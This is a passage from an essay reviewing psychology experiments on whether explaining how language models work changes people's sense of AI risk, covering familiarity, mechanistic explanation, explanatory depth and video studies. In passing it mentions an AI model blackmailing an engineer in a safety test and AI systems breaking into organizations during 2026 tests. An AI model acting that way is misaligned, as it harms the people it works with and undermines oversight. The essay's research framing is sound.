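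People may also get used to a technology without learning how it works. In the 2013 replication, participants gave the least risky item on their list a score of 10 and rated everything else relative to it. X-rays averaged 20 and nuclear power 64, although both involve radiation. Few patients could explain how an X-ray machine works, but they have had X-rays without obvious harm. If this kind of familiarity reassures people, using ChatGPT every day should calm them more than a lesson on transformers would.

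Another limit is that these studies compare different hazards, not one person's fear of a hazard before and after learning about it. People can be more afraid of poorly understood hazards even if learning about a particular hazard doesn't make them less afraid of it.

A risk can be "unknown" in two ways, which *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a Nieman Reports guide for journalists, lists as separate reasons for fear. The risk can be hard to understand, or science may not have enough answers about it. A good explainer reduces the first problem but may reveal the second to viewers who had assumed engineers knew what they were doing.

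Explainers might also reassure people by showing that language models are useful. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which applies Slovic's approach to AI, reports that studies of many technologies have found that people tend to see the more useful ones as safer. The pattern does not appear in Fox-Glassman and Weber's averages, where the correlation between risk and benefit across the 30 items is about 0.06. Police work and firefighting, for example, score high on both. But different participants judged the risks and the benefits, so the averages can't show whether a person who comes to see more benefit in something also comes to see less risk in it.

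### Seeing a mechanism where there was an agent

Newport reassures his audience by telling them that an agent is a word guesser and a control program, with no intentions. Psychologists have found something similar in how people judge wrongdoers. In *Explaining Away Responsibility*, Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz (2005) gave college students and suburban residents short descriptions of bad behavior, each with a possible explanation that was either physiological, such as a chemical imbalance, or experiential, such as abusive parents. They also varied how many people with the same background were said to behave that way.

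Physiological explanations excused people more than psychological ones. *Did Your Brain Make You Do It?*, a newspaper article about the experiment by Schwartz and Monterosso, adds that a brain characteristic only weakly linked to violence excused people more than a psychological factor strongly linked to it. When the explanation was physiological, participants were also more likely to call the behavior "automatic" and less likely to think that character had anything to do with it. Schwartz and Monterosso call this "naïve dualism", the belief that either intentions or physical laws cause an act, but not both. They consider it a mistake, since every psychological state is also a state of the brain. Scott Alexander makes a related point about people doing math with brains that evolution produced.

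A viewer who reasons the same way about AI would conclude that if matrix multiplication produced the blackmail message, nothing intended it. But that conclusion is about blame, and an AI that isn't to blame for the message could still be dangerous.

In *Neuroscientific explanations and the stigma of mental disorder*, Loughman and Haslam (2018) combined experiments in which people read either a brain-based or a psychological and social explanation of a mental disorder. In the four experiments that measured perceived danger, the brain explanation made people with the disorder seem more dangerous, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (g = 0.254, 95 percent interval 0.037 to 0.471). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the brain explanation would rate the danger higher than a random reader of the other explanation about 57 percent of the time. The brain explanation did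 not reliably change how much readers blamed people with the disorder. An earlier analysis of 28 experiments, which also included genetic and other biological explanations, found less blame and more perceived danger.

Loughman and Haslam suggest two reasons. Readers may see a brain disorder as a permanent, hidden essence, or they may think that someone whose brain is at fault can't control what they do. The second reason would apply naturally to AI. A viewer who is told that an AI has no intentions may feel reassured, or may conclude that there is nobody in there to appeal to.

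Allen, Vold and colleagues (2019) separated these judgments in a later experiment, reported in *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*. They asked 330 Americans to sentence a man guilty of sexual assault. One group read that he had a large tumor in a brain region that controls impulses, another that psychologists had diagnosed him with an impulse control disorder, and a third that he was healthy. In the first two groups, the researchers also varied whether treatment had worked. Participants could impose up to four years in prison, followed by up to four years of involuntary hospital treatment, and then rated the man on scales from 1 to 7.

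| What participants read | Prison (years) | Hospital (years) | Blame | Danger to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor, which surgeons removed | 0.69 | 1.39 | 5.23 | 4.33 |
| Tumor, inoperable | 1.21 | 2.59 | 5.44 | 6.21 |
| Psychological disorder, therapy worked | 1.39 | 1.27 | 5.98 | 5.09 |
| Psychological disorder, therapy failed | 1.91 | 2.02 | 6.06 | 6.13 |

People blamed the man less when he had a tumor, whether or not surgeons could remove it. How dangerous he seemed depended mostly on whether treatment could help, and an inoperable tumor made him seem about as dangerous as a disorder that therapy had failed to help. If people judge AI the same way, a mechanical explanation should reassure them mainly when it leads them to think engineers can find and fix faults. Bergstrom and West's description of developers patching one failure after another would leave the opposite impression.

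The wider evidence on brain explanations in court is mixed. Allen and colleagues review some studies in which such evidence shortened sentences, others in which it made no difference, and one in which it led to more death penalty recommendations when the prosecution presented it. *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?* mentions two studies of impulsive offenders that found no effect on sentences outside death penalty cases. The effect on blame is probably real in some circumstances, but it is unreliable.

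People also start with different assumptions about defendants and chatbots. Everyone takes a defendant to be a person with a will, and the brain explanation weakens that impression. With a chatbot, people may be imagining a will that isn't there. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* that humans evolved to detect agents too readily, because mistaking the wind for a lion does little harm, while mistaking a lion for the wind may be fatal. They describe another team's experiment in which people walked through a virtual forest looking for other beings. The forest had none, but participants told to expect one with 95 percent probability thought they saw more than those told 5 percent. Mist also increased false sightings, though less than expectation did.

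On this account, an explainer would work by making viewers less likely to expect a language model to have a mind. Reinecke and colleagues propose something similar for students. They suggest explaining how language models work and go wrong, then showing students a claim that a chatbot invented and revealing that it is made up. They have not tested the idea, and they aim to stop students from trusting false answers, not to change how dangerous AI seems to students.

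In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants judged an AI system to be more of a cause of a bad outcome than its user, and more to blame. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the outcome, at 67.9 against 38.1 for the user. A fifth of their written explanations mentioned the system's autonomy. A video that made the system seem less autonomous might therefore shift some of the blame to the user, but the experiment did not measure perceived danger. Experiments with videos that present AI as a machine, a tool or a companion come closer to testing whether seeing AI as having a mind is linked to seeing it as a threat.

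### Explanations that feel complete

Simple explanations can make readers too sure of their own judgment. In *The seduction of easiness* (2012), Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues gave laypeople easy or difficult texts arguing for scientific claims. After the easy texts, readers agreed more with the claims and were more willing to rely on their own judgment without consulting an expert. In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), Scharrer and other colleagues found the same pattern with real articles and named it the easiness effect. Laypeople who read articles for a general audience agreed more with the claims, and were more confident in that judgment, than those who read articles for experts.

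The second study shows that the effect does not depend on texts that researchers wrote for an experiment. Both studies come from the same research group, though, and both concern reading. A smoothly animated video is at least as easy to follow as a magazine article, so the effect probably occurs on YouTube too.

The easiness effect increases agreement with whatever claims a text makes, so it does not by itself make a technology seem safe. An easy-to-understand video warning that nobody can control AI should make viewers more confident that this is true. Perceived risk should fall only if the video plays down the danger, or if viewers decide for themselves that there is little danger and then see no need to ask anyone who disagrees. The second could plausibly happen with the many explainers that cover the mechanism well and never mention catastrophe, because viewers may feel that they now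 understand how AI works and saw nothing dangerous in it.

Details about parts and mechanisms can also make an explanation more satisfying than it should be. Allen and colleagues cite an experiment by Deena Weisberg and others in which people rated explanations of behavior more highly when they contained irrelevant neuroscience. The added information made it harder for people to tell good explanations from bad ones. Later studies found the same effect even after accounting for jargon and the prestige of neuroscience, although researchers disagree about whether pictures of brains make explanations more persuasive. "It's all matrix multiplication" is a similar kind of detail. It correctly describes the lowest level of the system, but it does little to explain why a model threatened an engineer.

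People do notice warning signs in an explanation. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes an experiment in which participants estimated numbers with advice from ChatGPT. They gave the advice more weight when it came with a verbal explanation, but less when the explanation gave them reason to think the advice was poor. ChatGPT was explaining its own answers rather than how it works, but the result suggests that presenters could prevent some of the overconfidence by pointing out what the mechanism doesn't explain.

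### Watching someone build a model

Some explainers show a skill as well as a mechanism. In Karpathy's longer videos, he writes the code for a small language model line by line. In *Easier Seen Than Done*, Kardas and O'Brien (2018) had people watch others perform skills such as pulling a tablecloth from under a set of dishes, throwing darts or doing the moonwalk. Across six experiments with 2,225 participants, the more often people watched, the more they believed they could do it too. When tested, those who had watched more were no better at darts, the moonwalk or an online game.

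Kardas and O'Brien think that repeated viewing teaches people which steps to take but not what the steps feel like. In their last experiment, people who had watched a juggling video and then simply held the pins became less confident that the video had improved their ability.

Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022) found a related effect with a harder skill. People who watched a short video of pilots landing a plane became more confident that they could land one themselves in an emergency, although the video taught them almost nothing that would help. Because the two sets of experiments used different skills and measures, the illusion is less likely to come from something peculiar to the tablecloth trick.

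For the thought "I could build this" to lower a viewer's sense of danger, the viewer would also have to think that something an amateur can build can't be very dangerous. Nobody has shown that people draw that conclusion, and some might instead worry about what other amateurs will build.

The remedy from the juggling experiment, holding the pins, may not work here either. Someone who downloads and runs *microgpt*, Karpathy's small model that generates names, will probably succeed and feel more confident. The equivalent of holding the pins would be trying to work out what one of the model's parameters does.

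### Trying to explain it yourself

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, found that people think they understand everyday devices better than they do. Their participants, mainly Yale students, rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood devices such as a zipper, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. They then wrote a full, step-by-step explanation of how some of these worked and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, and tended to fall further after they tried to answer a specific question about the mechanism. The researchers called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth.

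The illusion was much weaker for facts (such as the capitals of countries), procedures (such as how to bake cookies) and the plots of films. People know fairly well whether they can name a capital. With a device, they seem to confuse being able to see the parts, or look them up, with being able to explain how the parts produce the result. Animated explainers may strengthen this impression by showing visible parts for a language model, which has none.

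Researchers have repeatedly found that people become less confident in their understanding of something after trying to explain it, but the evidence that this changes their opinions is mixed. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked Americans to explain in detail how policies such as a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions would work. Their confidence in their understanding fell and their positions became more moderate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) closely repeated the experiment three times. They also found that people became less sure they understood the policies, but did not find that their positions became more moderate.

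This weakens the case that a failed explanation would make viewers take AI risk more seriously. The original theory predicted that viewers would become less certain, not more afraid. They might start to doubt that language models are harmless, or that they will kill everyone, depending on which they had been sure of. The failed replications suggest that viewers might not change their minds about the danger even after admitting that they understood less than they had thought.

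Most videos also don't ask viewers to explain anything. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, participants who had tried to explain a device then read an expert's explanation of it, and their ratings of their understanding went back up. Watching an explainer is more like reading the expert's explanation than like trying and failing to give one. To lower viewers' ratings of their own understanding, a presenter would have to ask them something that the lesson hasn't equipped them to answer. Asking why GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name her son when given her name, would work better than asking why a toy model with six parameters chooses "mat", which is too easy.

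### When the experts can't explain it either

Someone who fails to explain a zipper can assume that an engineer could, but a presenter explaining a language model may say that nobody can fully explain the model's answer. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Rabb (2016) tested whether other people's knowledge affects how well we think we understand something. They told participants about invented natural phenomena, such as a rock that glows. Some participants read that scientists had explained the phenomenon and others that scientists had not yet explained it, but no one was given an explanation. Those who thought that scientists understood it rated their own understanding higher. The difference disappeared when participants were told that the scientists were keeping their knowledge secret.

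A video that ends with the gaps in experts' knowledge should therefore counter the easiness effect, because viewers no longer feel that somebody has the answer and that they could get it if they wanted to. In Slovic's terms, the video makes the risk seem better known to the people exposed to it but less known to science. It may also increase dread if viewers conclude that people who can't explain a system can't control it.

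It is hard to say how much fear this would produce. In the 2013 replication, dread was the factor whose influence grew, so the size of the effect probably depends on whether viewers connect ignorance with loss of control. The Lemmy commenter who replied "Okay, but who cares?" accepted that no one can trace what the parameters do but didn't connect this with loss of control. People can also respond with delight to something inexplicable, as those who find AI magical seem to do.

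Opacity may also affect whether people attribute a mind to a machine. The In-Mind article suggests that treating AI like a person is a "coping strategy" for dealing with systems that even their engineers often can't explain, because other people are our most familiar model of something complicated that responds to us. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) provides some experimental support, since its participants were more inclined to attribute a mind to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably. An explainer could therefore make a model seem less like an agent by describing its mechanism, then partly reverse that effect by admitting that no one knows why the model does what it does.

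### The same facts, opposite conclusions

These processes describe a typical viewer, but people with different values may react to the same information in opposite ways. The best-known test of this with an unfamiliar technology concerned nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter on the scale of atoms and molecules. In the early 2000s, few Americans had heard much about nanotechnology, and polls found that those who had were more positive about it. According to *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), this finding led to the "familiarity hypothesis" that public support would grow with awareness.

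*The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (Braman, Kahan and colleagues, 2008), the working paper on the same research, reports a test of the idea on 1,862 Americans in December 2006. About 1,500 read only a two-sentence definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so read the definition, a paragraph on possible benefits, such as stronger materials and new treatments for disease, and a paragraph on possible harms, such as damage to the lungs or to privacy. All of them then rated the risks against the benefits on a four-point scale, where a higher number means a more favorable view.

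The researchers also measured participants' values. Individualists dislike restrictions on markets and private choices, while communitarians care more about collective interests. Hierarchs are comfortable with established authority, and egalitarians object to inequality, including inequality they attribute to business.

| Group | Definition only | Definition plus benefits and risks |
|---|---|---|
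| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| People who had heard little or nothing before | 2.51 | 2.51 |

The information did not change the average opinion, but hierarchical individualists became more favorable and egalitarian communitarians became less favorable. A researcher who looked only at the average would have concluded that the information had no effect on anyone.

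The experiment also casts doubt on the polls. Among people who read only the definition, 81 percent of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47 percent of the rest. But the familiar group was also less worried about private gun ownership, mad cow disease and pornography, and knowing about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. They were also more likely to be male, highly educated and individualistic. Kahan, in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), says the polls "have been confusing cause with effect", because people who like technology learn about new technologies before others do.

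The evidence that information drives people apart is suggestive but not overwhelming. Egalitarian communitarians were 0.08 points more favorable than hierarchical individualists without information and 0.24 points less favorable with it, a modest change on a scale from 1 to 4. About 350 people received information, and they were divided among four types, leaving fewer than 90 in each on average. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make statistical significance easier to reach by counting only differences in the predicted direction, but the difference between hierarchs and egalitarians as whole groups still reached only the 10 percent level. Using a separate group that received no information was a strength because participants had no earlier answer that they might want to change to seem open-minded.

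This is hard to apply to AI for two reasons. The paragraphs described nanotechnology's possible benefits and harms, not how it works, so the closest equivalent is a video about AI's uses and dangers. Political divisions over AI may also be different. Braman and colleagues expect people who distrust business to accept warnings about technology. But many warnings about AI come from AI companies, and some people who distrust business dismiss them as marketing for that reason, as commenters did under the Soares essay and Brown did in his reply to SciShow. Distrust of business could therefore make someone worry more about jobs or privacy but think a catastrophe less likely.

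### Predictions for different kinds of video

A single video can set off several of these processes, and in one like Karpathy's 2023 talk, some could raise a viewer's sense of danger while others lower it. The table therefore lists the predicted, not measured, effect of each process on its own on perceived catastrophic risk.

| Process | Predicted effect on perceived risk | Video most likely to trigger it |
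|---|---|---|
| AI becomes familiar | Lower, if dread falls too | A calm introduction that compares the model to autocomplete on a phone |
| Viewers see less agency | Lower for an AI takeover; uncertain for accidents and misuse | A breakdown of an agent into a word guesser and ordinary code |
| The explanation feels complete | Towards the video's own conclusion, or lower if it never mentions danger | A short animated overview that leaves out what nobody understands |
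| Watching creates an illusion of skill | Lower, if viewers think that anything they could build must be harmless | A coding demonstration that people watch without typing anything |
| Viewers fail to explain it themselves | Less certainty in either direction, and perhaps no change in opinion | A lesson that asks viewers to explain a particular answer from a large model |
| Viewers learn that experts can't explain it | Higher, especially if they connect this with loss of control | A talk that goes straight from the arithmetic to the inscrutable parameters |
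| Viewers interpret it through their values | Higher for some and lower for others, with little change on average | A video on AI's benefits and dangers |

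## Experiments on explainer videos and other messages about AI

Researchers can test how a video affects its viewers by randomly choosing who watches it. Those who watch and those who don't will start with similar opinions on average, so a large gap afterwards probably comes from the video. Comment sections can't provide this comparison because everyone in them chose to be there.

Several teams have run experiments with messages about language models. One team showed people a short video about next-word prediction but didn't ask them about danger. Another asked people whether humans might lose control of AI, but gave them reading material that combined how the models work with several other things. Neither experiment answers whether explainers make people dismiss the risk, though together they come fairly close.

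### One technology, three videos

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of an explainer video in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*. They made three videos, each under five minutes long. One presents a language model as a machine, one as a tool and one as a companion. These categories follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can explain a complicated thing's behavior by its physical workings, by what it is designed to do, or by its beliefs and intentions. All three videos have the same animated narrator, similar openings and endings, and the same point about the huge amount of text that models learn from.

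The machine video explains next-word prediction, attention, sampling and training, much as other explainers do. The narrator asks viewers to complete the sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the..." and to notice which words helped them. "Summer" narrows the places, for example, and "favorite" suggests something pleasant. The narrator compares this to attention.

Unlike Sanderson's short video, the script leaves out post-training and never mentions that a model's behavior is hard to explain. It also doesn't mention agents or catastrophe. The only reference to safety is at the end, where the narrator says that people should know how models work so that they can use them "more safely and effectively". This is the kind of explainer that the worriers have in mind, since viewers learn the mechanics and hear almost nothing alarming. The script doesn't push them towards dismissal, though,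 because it says that models "simply predict what word comes next" but not that they have no intentions or can't be dangerous.

Viewers of the machine video also answered four comprehension questions: what the mechanism for understanding context is called, how a model usually selects the next word, whether it needs a lot of data, and how it generates text. A viewer could answer all four correctly and still believe that an engineer could explain any answer a model gives.

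The tool video is about what models are good for and how to write a useful request. For instance, its narrator recommends asking for the top tourist attractions in Paris instead of writing "tell me about Paris". The companion video presents AI as much more humanlike than most public descriptions do. Its narrator says that talking to a model is like talking to a close friend "who truly cares about you", and calls language models "social and intelligent beings". The model appears as a box in the machine and tool videos and as a robot in the companion video.

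### What the videos changed

For their first study, in November 2024, Chen and colleagues recruited 470 US adults who had no background in computer science and said they knew little about AI. They randomly assigned each person to one of the videos or to no video, with just under 120 people in each group. All participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as reasoning, having intentions and feeling tired, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable). They also answered a few questions about their confidence, trust and feelings.

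| What people rated, from 1 to 7 | Average ratings that differed reliably |
|---|---|
| Mental capacities of language models | 2.76 after the companion video, 2.40 in the other three groups |
| Confidence in those ratings | 4.95 after any video, 4.47 with no video |
| Confidence in getting models to do what they want | 5.39 after the tool video and 5.15 after the machine video, 4.70 with no video |
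| Trust in models' results | 4.77 after the tool video, 4.31 after the companion video |
| Overall feeling about language models | 4.98 after the machine video, 4.48 with no video |
| Confidence that they could learn to program a model | None |

The machine video did not reliably change how much of a mind people saw in language models. The group that watched nothing averaged 2.44. The three groups that didn't watch the companion video averaged 2.40 overall, so the machine and tool groups together must have averaged about 2.38, only 0.06 points below the group that watched nothing. The margin of error on each group's average was about 0.15 points, so a fall of 0.2 points could have gone unnoticed, though not a large one.

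One reason may be that participants already attributed little emotional capacity to models, so those ratings had little room to fall. Across all groups, participants rated models fairly high on cognitive abilities such as remembering and doing computations, with an average of 4.60, but emotional capacities averaged only 1.75. The emotional category includes intentions, free will, beliefs and self-awareness, because people's ratings of these rose and fell with their ratings of emotions. Most participants would therefore already have agreed with Newport's reassurance that "there are no intentions."

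This weakens the case for one of the psychological routes to dismissal, in which a mechanical explanation calms viewers because they stop imagining that the model has a mind. Such an explanation may still calm people who do imagine one, such as the listener who wrote to Newport after reading about the blackmail test. The companion video shows that a short message can raise ratings. The increase remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were not simply repeating what they had heard.

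People who watched any of the videos were about half a point more confident in their ratings of models' minds than people who watched nothing, which fits the idea that an easy explanation makes people surer of their own judgment. The videos can't all have made people more accurate, because the companion group rated models as more human-like than the other groups did. None of the videos made people reliably more confident that they could learn to program a model, even with training. Watching other people land planes or throw darts can create an illusion of skill, but this may require seeing the skill demonstrated, and these videos showed no programming.

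Viewers of the machine video reported warmer feelings than people who saw no video, by an average of half a point on a scale from "extremely negative" to "extremely positive". This result bears most directly on the worry about explainers. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen viewer would report a warmer feeling than a randomly chosen person from the no-video group about 60 percent of the time.

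This result is tentative. The only reliable difference in feelings was between people who watched the machine video and people who watched no video, so the cause may have been five minutes of friendly animation rather than the explanation of mechanics. Feelings were also one of five secondary measures. The overall test for feelings had a p-value of 0.030, meaning that chance alone would produce differences this large about 3 percent of the time. That passes the usual 5 percent threshold but not the 1 percent threshold researchers often use when they test five things at once. The increase in confidence about using models would easily pass the stricter threshold.

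Most importantly, Chen and colleagues did not ask about catastrophic risk. Someone may like ChatGPT more after learning how it works and still think that AI could get out of control.

### Spotting an answer that contradicts itself

The second study, in August 2025, used the same videos with 604 new participants and also tested whether the videos affected what people did. Participants answered eight obscure factual questions, each with help from a made-up AI system called Theta. Theta gave the wrong answer on half of the questions and contradicted itself on half. For instance, one response said that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that the government had completely banned diving there, and then that several companies offered dives.

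Overall, people gave the same answer as Theta about 75 percent of the time, and which video they had watched made no reliable difference. But the machine group reacted more strongly to contradictions.

| Theta's response | Agreement in all four groups | Agreement after the machine video |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 85 percent | 87 percent |
| Self-contradictory | 62 percent | 57 percent |

The machine group's average hardly differed from the others' because these viewers agreed slightly more with consistent responses and less with contradictory ones. They had become more selective about which of Theta's responses to accept, without becoming more suspicious of it in general. This modestly favors mechanical explanations, since Bergstrom and West want their students to distrust fluent nonsense and a five-minute video seems to have helped a little with that.

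It is less clear that the extra care helped anyone find the right answer. Theta contradicted itself as often in its right answers as in its wrong ones, and across all groups people were correct about 45 percent of the time with either kind of response. This was below the 50 percent expected from guessing, mainly because people usually followed Theta when it was wrong.

The study also repeated the survey for ten of the original 40 mental capacities. The companion video again raised the ratings, and the videos' effects did not differ reliably between the two studies. The average rating for cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22 in the nine months between the studies. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because people had become more familiar with the technology, although the researchers had also changed their screening question from how much people knew about AI to how often they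 used it.

In the second study, people who watched the companion or tool video gave models lower cognitive ratings if they had already worked through Theta's answers. Seeing a model make mistakes therefore lowered people's opinion of its mental abilities, which explaining next-word prediction had not reliably done. A viewer's own experience with chatbots may matter more than an explainer's description of them.

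These participants differed from typical viewers. More than nine in ten of those in the first study had at least a bachelor's degree, and all of them were paid to watch. People who watch an explainer for fun might react differently. Both studies took place before the summer of 2026, when AI systems broke into real organizations during tests. A calm explanation might have a larger effect on someone who has just read that news, or it might seem less convincing.

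### Reading that nobody knows exactly how models work

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did ask about losing control of AI, although their aim was to test whether describing AI in human terms affects people's views of it. They gave 815 US adults without a computer science background seven or eight pages to read, and asked for their views before and after.

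One packet, about language models, began with a beginner's explanation from the internet company Cloudflare, which covers training data, neural networks and transformers. The packet then included an MIT Technology Review article about how nobody knows exactly why these models work as well as they do, and OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. A second packet covered recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. A third covered the dangers of AI, with material on catastrophic risks, Geoffrey Hinton's warnings and Anthropic's blackmail test.

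The packets on language models and on recommendation systems each came in two versions. One stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

After reading, people rated their agreement with three statements: that AI systems may increasingly act in ways nobody fully understands, that future systems may harm humans in ways humans can't control, and that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced systems. Higher scores mean more concern in the table's second column and a more favorable view in the last two.

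| Packet | Loss of control, after reading | AI's effect on society, before | AI's effect on society, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human terms | 2.88 | 2.20 | 2.33 |
| Language models, neutral terms | 2.81 | 1.84 | 1.97 |
| Recommendation systems, human terms | 2.44 | 2.13 | 2.23 |
| Recommendation systems, neutral terms | 2.49 | 2.05 | 2.09 |
| Dangers of AI | 3.07 | 2.25 | 1.85 |

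Scores for loss of control were higher before the reading in every group, at about 3.2, but the drop isn't evidence that the reading calmed anyone. The earlier statements were different and much easier to accept, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. The only valid comparison is between the groups' scores after reading.

The wording made little difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the two topics, the answers about loss of control were about seven times as likely if human terms had no effect as if they had an effect of the size the team considered plausible. The result for the language model packet alone was inconclusive. This is more evidence that removing human terms from a description does little to reduce concern, at least when the facts stay the same.

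The subject of the packet seems to have mattered much more. With the two versions of each combined, people who read about language models scored 2.85 on loss of control, and those who read about recommendation systems scored 2.46. People who read about dangers scored 3.07, so explaining language models and adding that nobody fully understands them took readers more than halfway from the recommendation systems score to the dangers score. Hou and colleagues did not test this difference, because their question was about wording. But even if answers were as spread out as a five-option scale allows, chance would produce a gap this large in only about one in a hundred experiments.

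This appears to support the view that learning about language models unsettles people. It is the best experimental evidence for that view here, but it has several weaknesses.

- One of the three statements, that nobody fully understands what AI does, is close to what the MIT Technology Review article had just told them. If that statement accounted for the whole difference, however, the two groups would have had to differ on it by more than a full point.
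- The article connects ignorance with control, calling a better understanding "a crucial step towards controlling future models". Participants also had to answer a reading question about why understanding matters, and the correct answer was that it would reduce the risks of future models. Most explainers don't make this connection for their viewers.
- The announcement of o1-preview compares the model's results on hard tests to those of PhD students. Some readers may have been alarmed by the ability and not by the opacity.
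- Every group read something. People who had just spent half an hour on Netflix suggestions may have had Netflix in mind when they answered questions about "AI systems", which could have made them less worried than if they had read nothing.

Hou and colleagues also removed 63 of the 400 people in the language model groups, but only 19 of the 400 in the recommendation groups, for doing badly on the reading questions. Uneven removal can undermine random assignment, because the people who remain may be more careful readers. It probably doesn't explain the gap, because the 63 would have needed an average score of about 0.4 to close it, far below the average of any group.

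The people who read about language models also became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society, by 0.13 points in both versions, though this change doesn't pass the stricter threshold for an experiment with 13 outcomes. Yet they were more concerned about losing control than the people who read about recommendations. So the warmer feelings that followed the machine video could have come with more concern about catastrophe, less concern or no change.

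The packet about dangers had clearer effects. Its readers became much less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. A single sitting is therefore long enough to change people's minds about AI, and a good video should be able to do so too.

### Does worry about catastrophe push out other worries?

Critics such as Emily Bender argue that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three experiments, they showed a total of 10,800 people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasized its benefits.

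The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them much more. At least over the length of a survey, worrying more about one danger of AI doesn't seem to make people worry less about the others.

This counts against the idea that SciShow's viewers will stop caring about bias or deepfakes because Hank Green warned them about extinction. It doesn't show whether fear of catastrophe falls after an explainer like Bergstrom and West's course, which draws attention to made-up facts and has little about loss of control. If worrying about one risk doesn't reduce worry about another, such a course should leave that fear roughly where it was. But the course might still lower it by making AI look incompetent. Headlines about bias don't test this possibility, because a biased system can be very capable.

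### Adding the mechanism to a warning

A mechanical explanation might be more useful as part of a warning than alone. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about AI answers to health questions with 500 US adults. One group saw only the usual notice that "AI can make mistakes". The other four read a series of cards about risks, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. Two of these groups read about general risks of language models, and the other two read about risks specific to health. One group in each pair first read cards about how models work, including that they generate text by probability and can't easily trace their sources.

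The risk cards lowered trust in language models for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 5. Cards about health lowered it more than general ones. Adding the mechanism seemed to lower trust further, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but this was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.071). A larger study might find a small effect. Neither the risks nor the mechanism made people more confident about deciding when to use a model.

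So describing the specific danger had more effect than explaining where it comes from. If the same is true of catastrophic risk, adding one concrete case to a video, such as the break-ins during security tests, would change viewers' concern more than explaining more clearly how attention works in the model. This is a guess, because Zhou and colleagues asked only about health and no group read about the mechanism without the risks.

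Their participants' written comments also show that people check an explanation against their own experience. One wrote that the cards about how models work explained "a lot about the kinds of results I have gotten". Another objected that a model "will tell me the source sometimes". A viewer who has watched an agent fix a difficult bug might likewise reject even an accurate video about word prediction.

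The risk cards lowered trust most among people who scored lowest on a two-question quiz about language models. These people had also trusted the models most at the start. Explainers might therefore affect beginners most, but the result was exploratory and concerned the risk cards in general, not the mechanism specifically.

A warning can also change how people respond to AI, even if it doesn't explain how the models work. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed a political topic with a language model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences saying that people can prompt models to persuade or manipulate, and that models may present information selectively. This warning roughly halved how far their opinions moved, but had no significant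 effect on their trust in generative AI overall.

The warning said that models "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information". That is nearly the opposite of Newport's account, in which an agent has no intentions, and of the machine video, which describes only calculations. Yet the warning made people harder to persuade, and the machine video made viewers quicker to reject contradictory answers. People evidently don't need a particular theory of a model's mind to become more careful with it. But both messages affected trust in a model's answers, and neither experiment measured how dangerous people thought AI was.

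Another approach is to show people the randomness in a model's answers. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people from a university a single answer from GPT-4 at some points in a session and ten different answers to the same question at others. The researchers expected the variety to reveal that a model samples from probabilities, so that people would trust it less and see it as less human.

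One question was a puzzle about three girls, in which Clarissa is the one with an elder brother. Of the ten answers on one screen, only two named Clarissa from start to finish, and most began by naming Keira, who is the oldest in her family.

Swoopes and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in trust or in how human the model seemed, but they had so few participants that they could have detected only a large effect. The interviews suggest that some participants saw the mechanism and still drew conclusions the designers hadn't intended. When the model gave ten similar answers to a question about who invented the lightbulb, one person took the similarity as a sign that the model was "pretty reliable". Another thought that the extra facts in the different answers showed how much it knew.

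### The missing experiment

None of these experiments tests the two predictions about explainers against each other. That would take a study in which one group learns only how a language model works, another also learns that nobody can fully explain what it does, and both then answer the same questions about catastrophe. A limited search, which included work from 2026, found no such study and no experiment that taught people how models work and then measured their support for regulation.

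Four groups would be enough:

| Group | What it watches | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A video of the same length about something else | The starting point |
| 2 | The mechanics only | Whether the mechanics lower perceived risk |
| 3 | The mechanics, then the gaps in understanding | Whether the gaps cancel or reverse the effect |
| 4 | The gaps in understanding only | Whether people need the mechanics to be alarmed |

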